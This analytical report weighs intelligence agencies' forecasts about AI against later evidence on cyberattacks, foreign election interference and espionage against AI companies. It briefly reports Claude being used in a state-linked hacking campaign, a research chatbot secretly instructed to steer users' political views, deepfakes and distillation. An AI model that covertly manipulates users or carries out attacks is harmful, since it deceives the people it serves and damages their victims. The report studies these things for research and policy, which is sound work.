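The difference matters to anyone who planned around the forecast. Suppose a hospital decided in mid-2025 not to have staff watch its network at night, because a human intruder usually needs days to find the patient records. Anthropic said Claude made thousands of requests during the campaign, often several per second. Against an attack at that speed, the hospital would need defences that react automatically, and sooner than it would have expected from the NCSC's wording.

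### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

The NCSC's main forecast was about software flaws, and people did find far more of them in 2026. More than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

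Although the share held steady at 1.4%, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled if the figures are right, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 out of 100,000 in 2026. The 2026 share could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws found in the autumn.

British officials interpreted the situation differently. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. Both accounts can be true if attackers used more flaws but did not attack many more organisations. The number of flaws is a poor guide to the number of victims, because a few flaws in a widely used program might lead to more incidents than a thousand in programs that hardly anyone uses. In May 2026 ASD warned 340 organisations about flaws in cPanel, a program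 for managing websites, and the warning led to the confirmation of more than 60 incidents.

Much of the surge in reported flaws reflects work by defenders. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The count excludes flaws that attackers find and keep secret.

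A software fix protects only those who install it. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed, then attack anyone still using the old one. AI can speed up that comparison. A company that updates its software every three months could therefore be in more danger after a burst of newly discovered and fixed flaws than before it, even if the software itself is getting safer.

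The forecast on known flaws therefore looks broadly right, but the evidence for it is indirect. The NCSC predicted that AI would lead to more attacks on unpatched systems. ASD has reported faster exploitation and VulnCheck's figures imply more exploited flaws, but neither shows how often attackers used AI models.

### Are there more attacks?

The NCSC also forecast that AI would almost certainly lead to more frequent and more intense cyber threats. The agencies' incident counts give this forecast only mixed support. The latest British figures come from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, and the earlier ones from the review published in October 2025. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) gives Australia's figures for both years.

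| Incidents | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain: needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 |
| Britain: nationally significant | 204 | 80 |
| Australia: ASD responded | 1,253 | 1,524 |
| Australia: against federal government or critical infrastructure | 461 | 576 |
| Australia: against national security or systems of national significance | 50 | 23 |

Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, serious cyber incidents in Britain fell by about 60% in the year when AI was expected to make the threat worse. Australia's total rose by a fifth, but incidents in its most sensitive category fell by more than half. None of Australia's 1,524 incidents stopped an essential system from working.

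ASD thought the rise in its total likely reflected better awareness and reporting. Its own warnings probably contributed too, since an agency that looks harder finds more incidents whether or not attackers have changed. ASD sent almost 80% more warnings than the year before, and they helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, which exceeds the total's increase of 271. This comparison is only suggestive, because some of those incidents would have come to light anyway and ASD's warnings had also uncovered incidents in earlier years.

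The word "attack" can mislead here too. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reported Horne's figures that June. If the NCSC counted only 80 nationally significant incidents from all sources in a full year, most of those 200 attacks must have failed or done little damage.

None of this refutes the forecast, which runs to 2027. A count of incidents also doesn't measure their severity. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from one attack in 2025, and the NCSC said the attack contributed to Britain's weak economic growth that quarter. Still, the agency's own figures should eventually support a judgement of "almost certain", and by August 2026 they had not.

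In November 2026 Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the following months. The next review should make this easy to check a year later. If it lists another 80 serious incidents, his warning was either wrong or premature.

### Why the agencies still recommend the basics

Horne attributed the coming rise to weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for decades and that AI now lets attackers find and exploit on a large scale. He said it was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". A company that had fixed those weaknesses would face much less risk.

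The best evidence for this is how attacks begin. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large British organisations started with a flaw in an internet-connected system, a deceptive message, misuse of a real account, or a remote-access service. Martin reported that even hackers linked to states often got in through flaws that already had a fix. In August 2025, the ransomware group Akira was attacking Australian organisations through a known flaw in SonicWall security devices. ASD identified about 40 organisations that might be vulnerable, many of them in critical infrastructure, and said that attacks declined after it published an alert.

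Organisations should therefore follow the usual advice, which is to install updates quickly, replace old systems, and require a second proof of identity at login. The Dutch national cyber assessment for 2025, which the AIVD quotes, likewise tells the average organisation to start with the basics.

However, the 88% figure counts how intruders got in, not how well victims had protected themselves, so it does not show that basic measures would have stopped 88% of incidents. Some flaws in internet-facing systems have no fix when attackers first use them, and an employee of a well-run company can still believe a convincing phone call. In August 2025, callers twice impersonated a Melbourne bank employee to the bank's help desk, using the employee's real staff number, to get colleagues' names, job titles and phone numbers. ASD reported call-centre noise in the background, which suggests that the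 callers were people in a busy room rather than a chatbot, though a voice model could make the same call to many banks.

Familiar methods are also compatible with heavy use of AI, so the 88% can't tell us how much AI contributed.

ASD has become less confident that basic security measures are enough. In April, ASD (2026) wrote that strong fundamentals remain an important foundation even against frontier AI, but that "the new age of AI will require more". It advised organisations to consider using AI to find and protect their weak points.

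The British government has already used frontier AI to search its networks for security problems. The pilot, called Project DROMOS and meant to last four weeks, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks.

The AIVD left open whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. The NCSC now says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own the systems, can monitor and change them, and can decide what normal behaviour looks like. This is a good argument for a bank with a large security team, but a weaker one for a small dental practice that has not changed anything on its computers since they were installed.

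In 2025, the NCSC forecast only a remote chance, 5% or less, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore considered a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems almost certain. Defenders could then gain an advantage on average while a dental practice, and thousands of organisations like it, became much easier to attack.

### The new forecasts to 2028

In its November 2026 review, the NCSC judged it highly likely that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028. It also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would by then "routinely" use AI in hacking for geopolitical ends. It called China the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure.

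The ransomware forecast specifies a type of attack, a type of victim and a date, so it is better than most. But people could disagree about what counts as "AI-powered", as they could about PST's "key role". APT 28's software already used a model to generate commands in 2025. If a criminal adds the same feature to ordinary ransomware and locks a water company's billing system, the forecast will have come true, though the feature may have made no difference to the attack.

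The forecast about states is even easier to satisfy. A Russian officer who uses a chatbot every morning to translate stolen emails is using AI routinely, but he may be no more dangerous than a colleague who translates them with a dictionary. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the same review, the NCSC said that AI was highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile hackers but unlikely to change their goals fundamentally.

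States can also threaten infrastructure without AI. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people. In Constantin's summary of its case study, the NCSC attributes no part of the attack to AI.

The NCSC's press release on the review was headlined *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years*. The headline presents the attacks as certain, but "highly likely" leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens.

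## AI-enabled interference checked against elections and experiments

Forecasts about foreign interference are easier to check than forecasts about hacking, because an election has a fixed date and some governments report afterwards on what they saw.

The BfV, CSIS, ASIO and the Norwegian Intelligence Service all say in some form that fabricated media and automated messages strengthen foreign interference, or soon will. Canada provides the best test because one of its agencies published a forecast about AI, with probabilities, shortly before the federal election of 28 April 2025, and officials published their findings that October.

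### Canada's forecast

The forecast is in *Cyber Threats to Canada's Democratic Process* (2025), a report solely on AI that Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) published in March. CSE is Canada's signals intelligence service and the parent of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.

| CSE's judgement before the election | Probability on CSE's scale | What officials reported afterwards |
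|---|---|---|
| China, Russia and Iran will use AI tools to try to interfere | Very likely (75–89%) | No significant use of generative AI by hostile states |
| China-linked actors will target Chinese communities in Canada | Very likely | An operation on WeChat, and another against a candidate from the Hong Kong democracy movement |
| Most foreign AI-generated content gains little visibility | Likely (60–74%) | Most foreign disinformation, with or without AI, gained little traction |
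| Criminals will use the election for scams | Likely | Fake articles and videos of party leaders promoted scams |
| Disinformation or AI-enabled hacking will fundamentally undermine the election | Very unlikely (10–24%) | No detected incident had a material impact |

On CSE's scale, "very unlikely" means a 10–24% chance, which would be alarmingly high for an election losing its integrity. CSE's own summary puts the chance at "roughly 10-30%". CSE didn't use the scale's lower step, "almost no chance". It says its percentages do not come from statistical analysis, so they are better read as a ranking of its worries than as odds.

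CSE also found 102 reports of people using generative AI to influence 41 of the 151 national elections in 2023 and 2024, counting the European Parliament election as 27 separate ones. Its previous report had found only one case between 2021 and 2023. CSE linked 19% of the cases to Russia or its supporters, 11% to China, 2% to Iran and 17% to domestic actors. It could not attribute 49% to anyone.

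Such totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a study that found 215 deepfake cases across 50 countries in 2024. It also cites a review of 78 political uses of AI that year, half of which showed no intent to deceive.

### What officials recorded

The Security and Intelligence Threats to Elections Task Force, made up of CSIS, CSE, the foreign ministry and the federal police, monitored Canada's general election from 24 March to 5 May 2025. In an annex to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*, it reported that it "did not observe any significant use of generative AI by hostile state actors" and that their methods were broadly similar to those in earlier elections.

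The operation with the largest audience took place on WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. Its most popular news account, which Canadian intelligence links to a commission of the Chinese Communist Party, published contrasting stories about Mark Carney, the prime minister and Liberal leader. About 30 smaller accounts then coordinated to boost the stories. They received an estimated one to three million views, but the task force could not tell how many came from Canada.

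The other Chinese operation targeted Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate in Toronto. In December 2024, Hong Kong's police had offered a HK$1 million bounty for his arrest. During the campaign, fake accounts spread posts about the bounty, and some Chinese platforms filtered searches for his name so that users found only the bounty and the arrest warrant. This kind of censorship doesn't require AI, because a list of blocked words is enough.

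Russia used a network of websites to republish stories from its state media, mostly about Carney. The stories had so few views that the task force thought Canadians were unlikely to have seen them.

The most noticeable deepfakes came from scammers. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) describes seven fake videos of Carney, made to look like television interviews, that sent viewers to scam websites. The task force judged that such scams had no direct connection to the election or to foreign interference.

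A panel of five senior civil servants decides whether an incident threatens a free and fair election. It met eight times between 24 March and 30 April and concluded that none of the incidents detected had a material impact.

CSE belongs to the task force, so it helped assess its own forecast. But it had no obvious reason to underreport AI, since that made its main prediction look worse. Officials also admitted that they had probably missed things, and one said that keeping track of everything online was "probably impossible", according to CP24's *‘Instances’ of foreign election interference observed, but didn’t impact 2025 vote* (2025).

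Outside researchers reached similar conclusions. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* found no evidence of material covert foreign interference, but judged that both China and the United States had affected the political environment. The Observatory coordinates a research network that the Government of Canada (2025) paid C$5.5 million to create, so it is not entirely separate from the government.

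*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, a study based on 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, classed 5.86% of election-related images as deepfakes. Most of the deepfakes were benign, and the harmful ones drew little attention. The study is useful evidence about English-speaking social media, but it didn't cover WeChat, where the biggest foreign operation took place.

### Use, reach and effect

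If a Russian officer has a language model write a thousand false articles about a Canadian candidate, he has used AI to interfere, even if no Canadian reads them. An agency can therefore be right that AI was used even when the campaign reached very few people. A campaign that reaches millions may still not change their minds or their votes.

CSE's main forecast was about use, because CSE predicted only that China, Russia and Iran would *attempt* to interfere using AI tools. A single operation with AI-written posts would have made it true, even if nobody read them. The forecast was therefore consistent with the same report's judgements that most such content would probably go unnoticed and that the election would very probably survive.

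The record supports CSE's expectations about reach and effect more clearly than its expectations about use. The forecast about use may have been right, since the word "significant" does not rule out minor uses of AI and text written by a model can be impossible to recognise, but the public findings do not show that it was.

David Morrison, the deputy foreign minister and a member of the panel, told MPs in early 2026 that AI interference was "only a matter of time" but gave no date, according to Global News' *As AI ‘very quickly’ blurs truth and fiction*.

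Reach is easier to measure than effect, but page views can mislead. After the panel received a briefing on the Russian websites, the task force warned journalists about "large language model grooming", the kind of attempt to influence chatbots that the Norwegian Intelligence Service also reported. If some of the Russian sites were meant for chatbots, their small human audience would be a poor measure of their reach, because a voter might get the same claim from a chatbot without visiting the site.

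Effect is the hardest of the three to establish. The panel considered each incident's reach, scale, credibility and lifespan. These criteria mostly describe the operation and its audience, not what voters did afterwards. Low reach is a good reason to expect little effect, so the finding on the Russian sites is convincing. The finding on WeChat is less certain because nobody knows how many Canadians saw the posts.

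An election result can't show whether interference had an effect either. Researchers in Taiwan found a network of more than 14,000 accounts, some with AI-generated profile pictures, that attacked Lai Ching-te before the presidential election of January 2024. Lai won, but he might have won by more without the attacks.

### Campaigns with and without AI

Two other cases suggest that having an audience matters more to a campaign than using AI. In the first, during the Liberal Party's leadership race in early 2025, the WeChat account that later wrote about Carney disparaged his rival Chrystia Freeland. SITE Task Force's *Threats to the Liberal Party of Canada 2025 leadership campaign* (2025) estimates that two to three million users worldwide saw the campaign, and that its articles received over 140,000 interactions in less than a week. The report does not mention AI. The operators already had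 WeChat's most popular news account and more than 30 other accounts to support it.

AI was central to the second case. In October 2024 the Russian campaign STORM-1516 released a video in which a man accused Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abusing him at school. The video was a deepfake in which the man appeared to be a real former student at the school where Walz had taught. CSE thinks the makers probably researched former students to find a suitable face. The BfV also describes STORM-1516 in connection with Germany's 2025 election.

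This was a cruel and fairly skilful use of AI, and the deception would have been difficult without it. But the accusation attracted significant attention only after influential American commentators took it up and shared the deepfake with their own audiences.

Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, used language models to write articles for imitation news websites. German intelligence counted only 800,000 views of its 700 sites between November 2023 and August 2024, or about 1,100 per site.

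When Canada's SITE Task Force assessed the Russian threat to a by-election in Alberta in the summer of 2025, it took into account how little engagement similar efforts had attracted in the general election (*Threats to the Battle River—Crowfoot by-election*, 2025).

### AI against expert persuaders

AI propaganda could be harmful despite its low reach in past elections, because it might be very persuasive once someone pays attention. Experiments can directly test how persuasive it is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader over 18,978 conversations.

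In the first three of their four experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, compared with an unrelated chat |
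|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, an AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

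The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims, true or false, predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when more of the claims were false.

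A foreign campaign that pretends to be a local voter would have to give up some of this advantage, because real people don't write 300 words in a second. But even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and a state could run thousands of copies at once, in any language, which it could not do with debaters.

A campaign would still need thousands of people willing to talk politics with a stranger for a quarter of an hour, which participants in the experiment were paid to do. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who replied to a follow-up five to ten months later. A campaign would therefore do best to hold its conversations shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

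### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opportunity to persuade its users. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After the participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups.

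For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment from the state to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the covert figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true shift could be zero. These percentage points are shares of voters, so they can't be compared directly with the points on Hackenburg's agreement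 scale.

The main obstacle was again reach. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, 40% never saw basic income mentioned. But even among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

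The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded as much as the one in the British experiments, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months. This is a very rough calculation across two studies, but it suggests that the long-term gap could be much smaller than 21 to 1.

Users in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. A company or a state that pushed harder would probably have more effect, but would also be easier to catch.

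The experiment is most relevant to the services' claim where a state controls a chatbot, as the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service fears with DeepSeek. If a tenth of a country's voters used such a chatbot and it moved them by one point, the national result would shift by a tenth of a point. That could decide an extremely close election, but hardly any other. Basic income was also an easier subject to persuade people on, since few Americans have firm views about it. But a state could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it, and Velez and colleagues didn't test that.

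Their results apply less to fake accounts on social media. A false persona in a political chat group needn't wait for someone to mention the economy, because people there are already talking about politics. It could hold something closer to the open conversation, though with people who may already have made up their minds and can leave at any time.

### Harm that vote counts miss

The services can reply that they never claimed AI would swing elections. They also worry about damage to public trust, the intimidation of candidates and the abuse of women in politics, which would not show up in an election result.

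This reply is strong where there is an identifiable victim. The panel concluded that the vote in Joe Tay's district was free and fair, but a candidate with a bounty on his head is seriously harmed whether or not it costs him votes. Other people from Hong Kong may also see his treatment and decide not to stand, which a count of votes would not show.

Deepfake pornography works in the same way, and here AI is essential. CSE found sexual deepfakes of politicians in at least six of the 151 elections it studied, and almost all the targets were women. In June 2024, British media reported 400 digitally altered pornographic pictures of more than 30 prominent women politicians. CSE thinks somebody probably used such material at least once to sabotage a candidate's campaign.

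The argument about trust is harder to assess. Lloyd (2026), the task force's chair, warned a committee of MPs in her opening remarks, *PROC*, that "any perceived threat" can erode trust in Canada's institutions. If so, official warnings about AI could also erode trust. The panel saw a related risk and kept details of the Russian websites out of its public briefings to avoid giving them an audience. Surveys that asked the same voters about their trust in elections before and after a campaign would help, especially if they also recorded who had seen a fake and who had only heard a warning.

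However, CSE attributes the vast majority of the pornographic deepfakes to criminals and other non-state actors, and it thinks most were not part of a deliberate influence campaign. The deepfakes are good evidence that people use AI to hurt politicians, but weak evidence that AI has made foreign states more powerful.

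## Warnings and cases of espionage against AI companies and research

Claims about espionage are harder to check than claims about elections, because a company may never learn that someone copied its files.

There is little public evidence that foreign states spy on AI companies in allied countries. The services describe the spies' methods fairly well, sometimes with dates and places, but these methods work against any technology company. In their recent annual reports and speeches, CSIS, the AIVD, the BfV and ASIO name no AI company as a victim. The best-documented cases are American, and in the most famous one, prosecutors failed to prove that the thief meant to help a foreign state.

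### Competitions that collect business plans

The most detailed allied warning concerns pitch competitions, where founders present their companies to judges and investors. It appears in *Safeguarding Western Tech Startups*, a joint bulletin by CSIS and American agencies, including the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (not to be confused with Britain's NCSC). CSIS announced the bulletin in *Canadian and U.S. intelligence partners issue guidance to protect Western tech startups* (2025).

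Organisations affiliated with the Chinese government or Communist Party have held these competitions in the United States, Canada and other countries for several years. Founders hope to win a paid trip to China, where they can compete for cash, subsidies and investment. Some competitions require them to disclose personal data, photographs and details of their patents, finances and marketing strategy. Founders may have to set up a company in China to receive the final prize. The agencies say foreign firms there often face state-sponsored attempts to acquire their technology.

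This warning is more specific than most because the agencies could quote the competitions' organisers. The host of a 2023 online competition in Atlanta wrote on a Chinese website that it would "attract overseas talent" to China. In 2024 a Chinese city government held competitions in the United States, Australia, Canada, Britain and elsewhere, and pressed the winners for passport and banking details. The China Association for Science and Technology, which helps the government acquire foreign technology, has received more than 7,400 pitches at its own annual competition since 2016, and says it collected 2,032 projects from 50 countries in 2024 alone.

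These figures show how many projects the organisers attracted, but don't measure whether founders lost anything. The agencies say that start-ups "can" lose their intellectual property, but they don't name one that did. Much of what they describe may also be legal, since many governments offer money to attract foreign companies. A founder who enters might get a good deal in China, but if the deal falls through, the judges still have the information she gave them.

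The agencies don't mention AI in the bulletin. They say that the Atlanta finalists included pitches on semiconductors and "intelligent transistors", and that the Chinese city accepted pitches in only seven fields. They name semiconductors, biomedicine, new energy and high-end manufacturing, but not the other three. AI may well be one of those three, but the bulletin is only indirect evidence of a threat to AI companies.

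Its advice on patents also suits some companies better than others. The agencies recommend applying for a patent before the competition, because disclosing an invention in public can make it unpatentable. This makes sense for a new transistor but less for a new way of training a model, because patent offices publish applications and it would be hard to prove that a rival was using the training method inside its own data centre. An AI company that relies on secrecy would do better to follow the agencies' other advice and decide beforehand what it won't reveal, even to interested judges.

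### Job advertisements from cover companies

CSIS attributes the job advertisements in its report for 2025 to China's civilian and military intelligence services, which it says take advantage of applicants' financial difficulties and career ambitions. Candidates who answer an advertisement contact the spies themselves and send in their employment history, whereas the spy team that Burgess exposed in 2024 had to search for promising Australians and contact them one by one.

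If a cover company advertised for a part-time machine-learning consultant and 300 engineers applied, their applications would show who works at which laboratory and on what. The spies could pay ten of them for reports, asking for something slightly more sensitive each time. The 290 rejected applicants might still be useful. CSIS warns that applicants' personal information can help spies target people close to them.

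CSIS doesn't report an advertisement like this, however. It says that the Chinese services want people with access to "proprietary or classified information", which could include an AI company's secrets. But it also says that most applicants are of little direct use because they lack access to privileged *government* information, which suggests that CSIS is mainly worried about state secrets.

CSIS also issued an alert in 2025 about a person linked to Chinese intelligence who was targeting Canadian academics. Its annual report doesn't say what those academics worked on, so it's unclear whether the case involved AI.

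### Investors, research partners and hackers

A foreign state can also learn a company's secrets by offering to invest in it. Investors normally ask to see a company's accounts, contracts and technology before they invest, so they learn a lot even if they then decide not to. American agencies have warned start-ups that foreign adversaries use investments to access sensitive data, according to ITPro's *'Foreign threat actors' are targeting US tech startups to steal IP*.

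Research agreements give similar access, and CSIS says the states behind them often hide their identity. A Canadian university might think it was working with a private company and find out years later that the company answered to a foreign army. CSIS reviews federal research funding for such risks, and AI is one of eleven areas on Canada's list of sensitive technologies, so AI projects that apply for federal money should draw attention. A partnership funded only by a company could escape that review.

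The Chinese hacking campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 targeted technology companies, among others, but Anthropic didn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them developed AI. CSIS's own examples of state hacking involve telecommunications networks and companies that deliver aid to Ukraine. CSIS also says that Russia tried to obtain goods illegally in Canada in 2025, including microelectronics, satellite communication technology and precision firearms. The microelectronics might be useful for AI, but CSIS says that Russia wanted these goods for its arms industry and its war.

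### The Secure Innovation guidance

The Five Eyes countries give technology companies joint advice on these dangers. The heads of their domestic security services announced five principles at a summit in October 2023, and a year later the countries launched shared guidance called Secure Innovation. The guidance began as a British project of the NCSC and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on security. CSIS's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) links to separate documents for companies and investors. Each country has its own version, as NZSIS explains in *Secure Innovation*.

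AI was prominent when the five services announced the principles. A statement in NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* reported "a sharp rise in aggressive attempts" by states to steal competitive advantage. It added that countries leading in fields such as AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would have the power to shape everyone's future. This explains why a state might want AI technology, but the statement gives no figure for the "sharp rise", which covers all kinds of technology.

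The guidance is for emerging technology companies in general, and most of what an AI start-up needs to know about a suspicious investor also applies to a biotechnology start-up. But AI companies are unusually vulnerable to theft because a trained model is a set of numbers in a file. A thief could copy the file and, with enough chips, start using the model the same day, whereas someone who steals a vaccine formula still has to build a factory and get the vaccine approved.

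### An insider at Google

The American case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how hard it can be to link a theft to a state. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment raised the number to over 1,000. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

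In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the trade secret convictions in place.

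Economic espionage under US law requires a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web explains in *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Ding had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government, and prosecutors had documents about plans to build a version of Google's computing platform for China's needs. The judge didn't think this was enough, and found "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

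On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The stated reason was theft of trade secrets, so the sanctions don't contradict the judge.

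A Canadian or German service could face the same difficulty. If an engineer in Toronto copied his employer's training software and started a company in Shanghai, CSIS might find no sign of a foreign state. The police would then investigate an ordinary theft, and CSIS would have no reason to include it in a report on espionage. Threat reports may therefore omit some thefts of AI technology because the thieves were working for themselves.

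Ding's case also concerns the infrastructure for making AI models more than the models. The hardware cases are even further from AI research, since someone can smuggle equipment without learning anyone's secrets. The Next Web reports that Taiwanese prosecutors detained an employee of the chip designer Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, and that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China.

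Allied services report no case like the Ding case. The German and Canadian reports for 2025 don't describe any prosecution for stealing AI technology. CSIS lists the economic espionage trial of a former employee of Hydro-Québec, an electricity company, but doesn't connect the case with AI.

### Distillation

A company that can't steal a rival's model can try to imitate it. In *distillation*, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, records the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. If the questions are hard programming problems, the weaker model can get better at programming without its developer finding or writing all the solutions. The developer never gets the file that contains the strong model, so the imitation may be worse than the original.

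Distillation is a normal technique that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had been victims of this. Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare, a website about national security law. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary busy customer could easily reach, so a developer can't find the culprits just by looking for heavy users.

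In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

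The three agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for covert, industrial-scale distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). His wording implies that some distillation doesn't cross that line, and he described the distillation that does as theft rather than espionage.

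No allied service co-authored the warning. This may have been deliberate, because allies had joined other warnings. CSIS had joined the Americans in the bulletin on pitch competitions, and all five countries had signed the June 2026 statement on AI and hacking. The AIVD, the BfV and CSIS don't treat distillation as espionage in their reports for 2025 either. Those reports cover the period before the American companies' complaints of February 2026, so the next editions will be a better test of whether the services see it that way.

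Under Canadian law, CSIS might be able to treat it as deceptive foreign-influenced activity, since it can involve opening thousands of accounts under false pretences. Showing harm to Canada would be harder, because the companies that complained are American.

The American accusations also weaken the AIVD's conclusion from DeepSeek that China can achieve remarkable things without the best chips. The three agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train its R1 and V3 models, and that the famous $5.6 million figure for its training costs leaves out the cost of the data it obtained this way. If they are right, DeepSeek's success depended partly on American models that other companies had trained at great expense, and a Chinese developer without access to those models would find it harder to repeat that success.

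| Case or warning | What the other side wanted | About AI itself? | Link to a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch competitions | Start-ups' technology, plans and staff | AI not mentioned | Organisers affiliated with the Chinese government or Communist Party |
| Job advertisements | Proprietary or classified information | AI not mentioned | Chinese intelligence services, according to CSIS |
| Linwei Ding | Google's AI chips and supercomputing software | Partly: the means of training models | Not proved in court |
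| Distillation | American models' answers | Yes | Government "likely" aware, according to US agencies |
| Nvidia and Super Micro cases | Chips and servers | No: hardware | None alleged in The Next Web's account |

### Why there are so few named cases

Secrecy only partly explains why AI cases are missing, since the services disclose other kinds of cases. The AIVD has named a Russian hacking group, the BfV has described a Chinese agent in the European Parliament, and Burgess has described a false consultant without identifying the official she approached. Any of them could describe a theft from an AI company in the same way. They might hold back if the investigations were still open, which is quite possible because many AI companies have only recently become valuable targets.

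Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A start-up about to raise money doesn't want investors to hear that a rival has its code. To reassure companies that report hacking, Australia's ASD tells them it isn't a regulator and won't share their information without their "express consent", as Martin reported. But the large developers have been fairly open. Google reported Ding and testified against him, and three of the leading American companies complained publicly about distillation. Small companies are probably more reluctant to report a theft, and they may not notice one.

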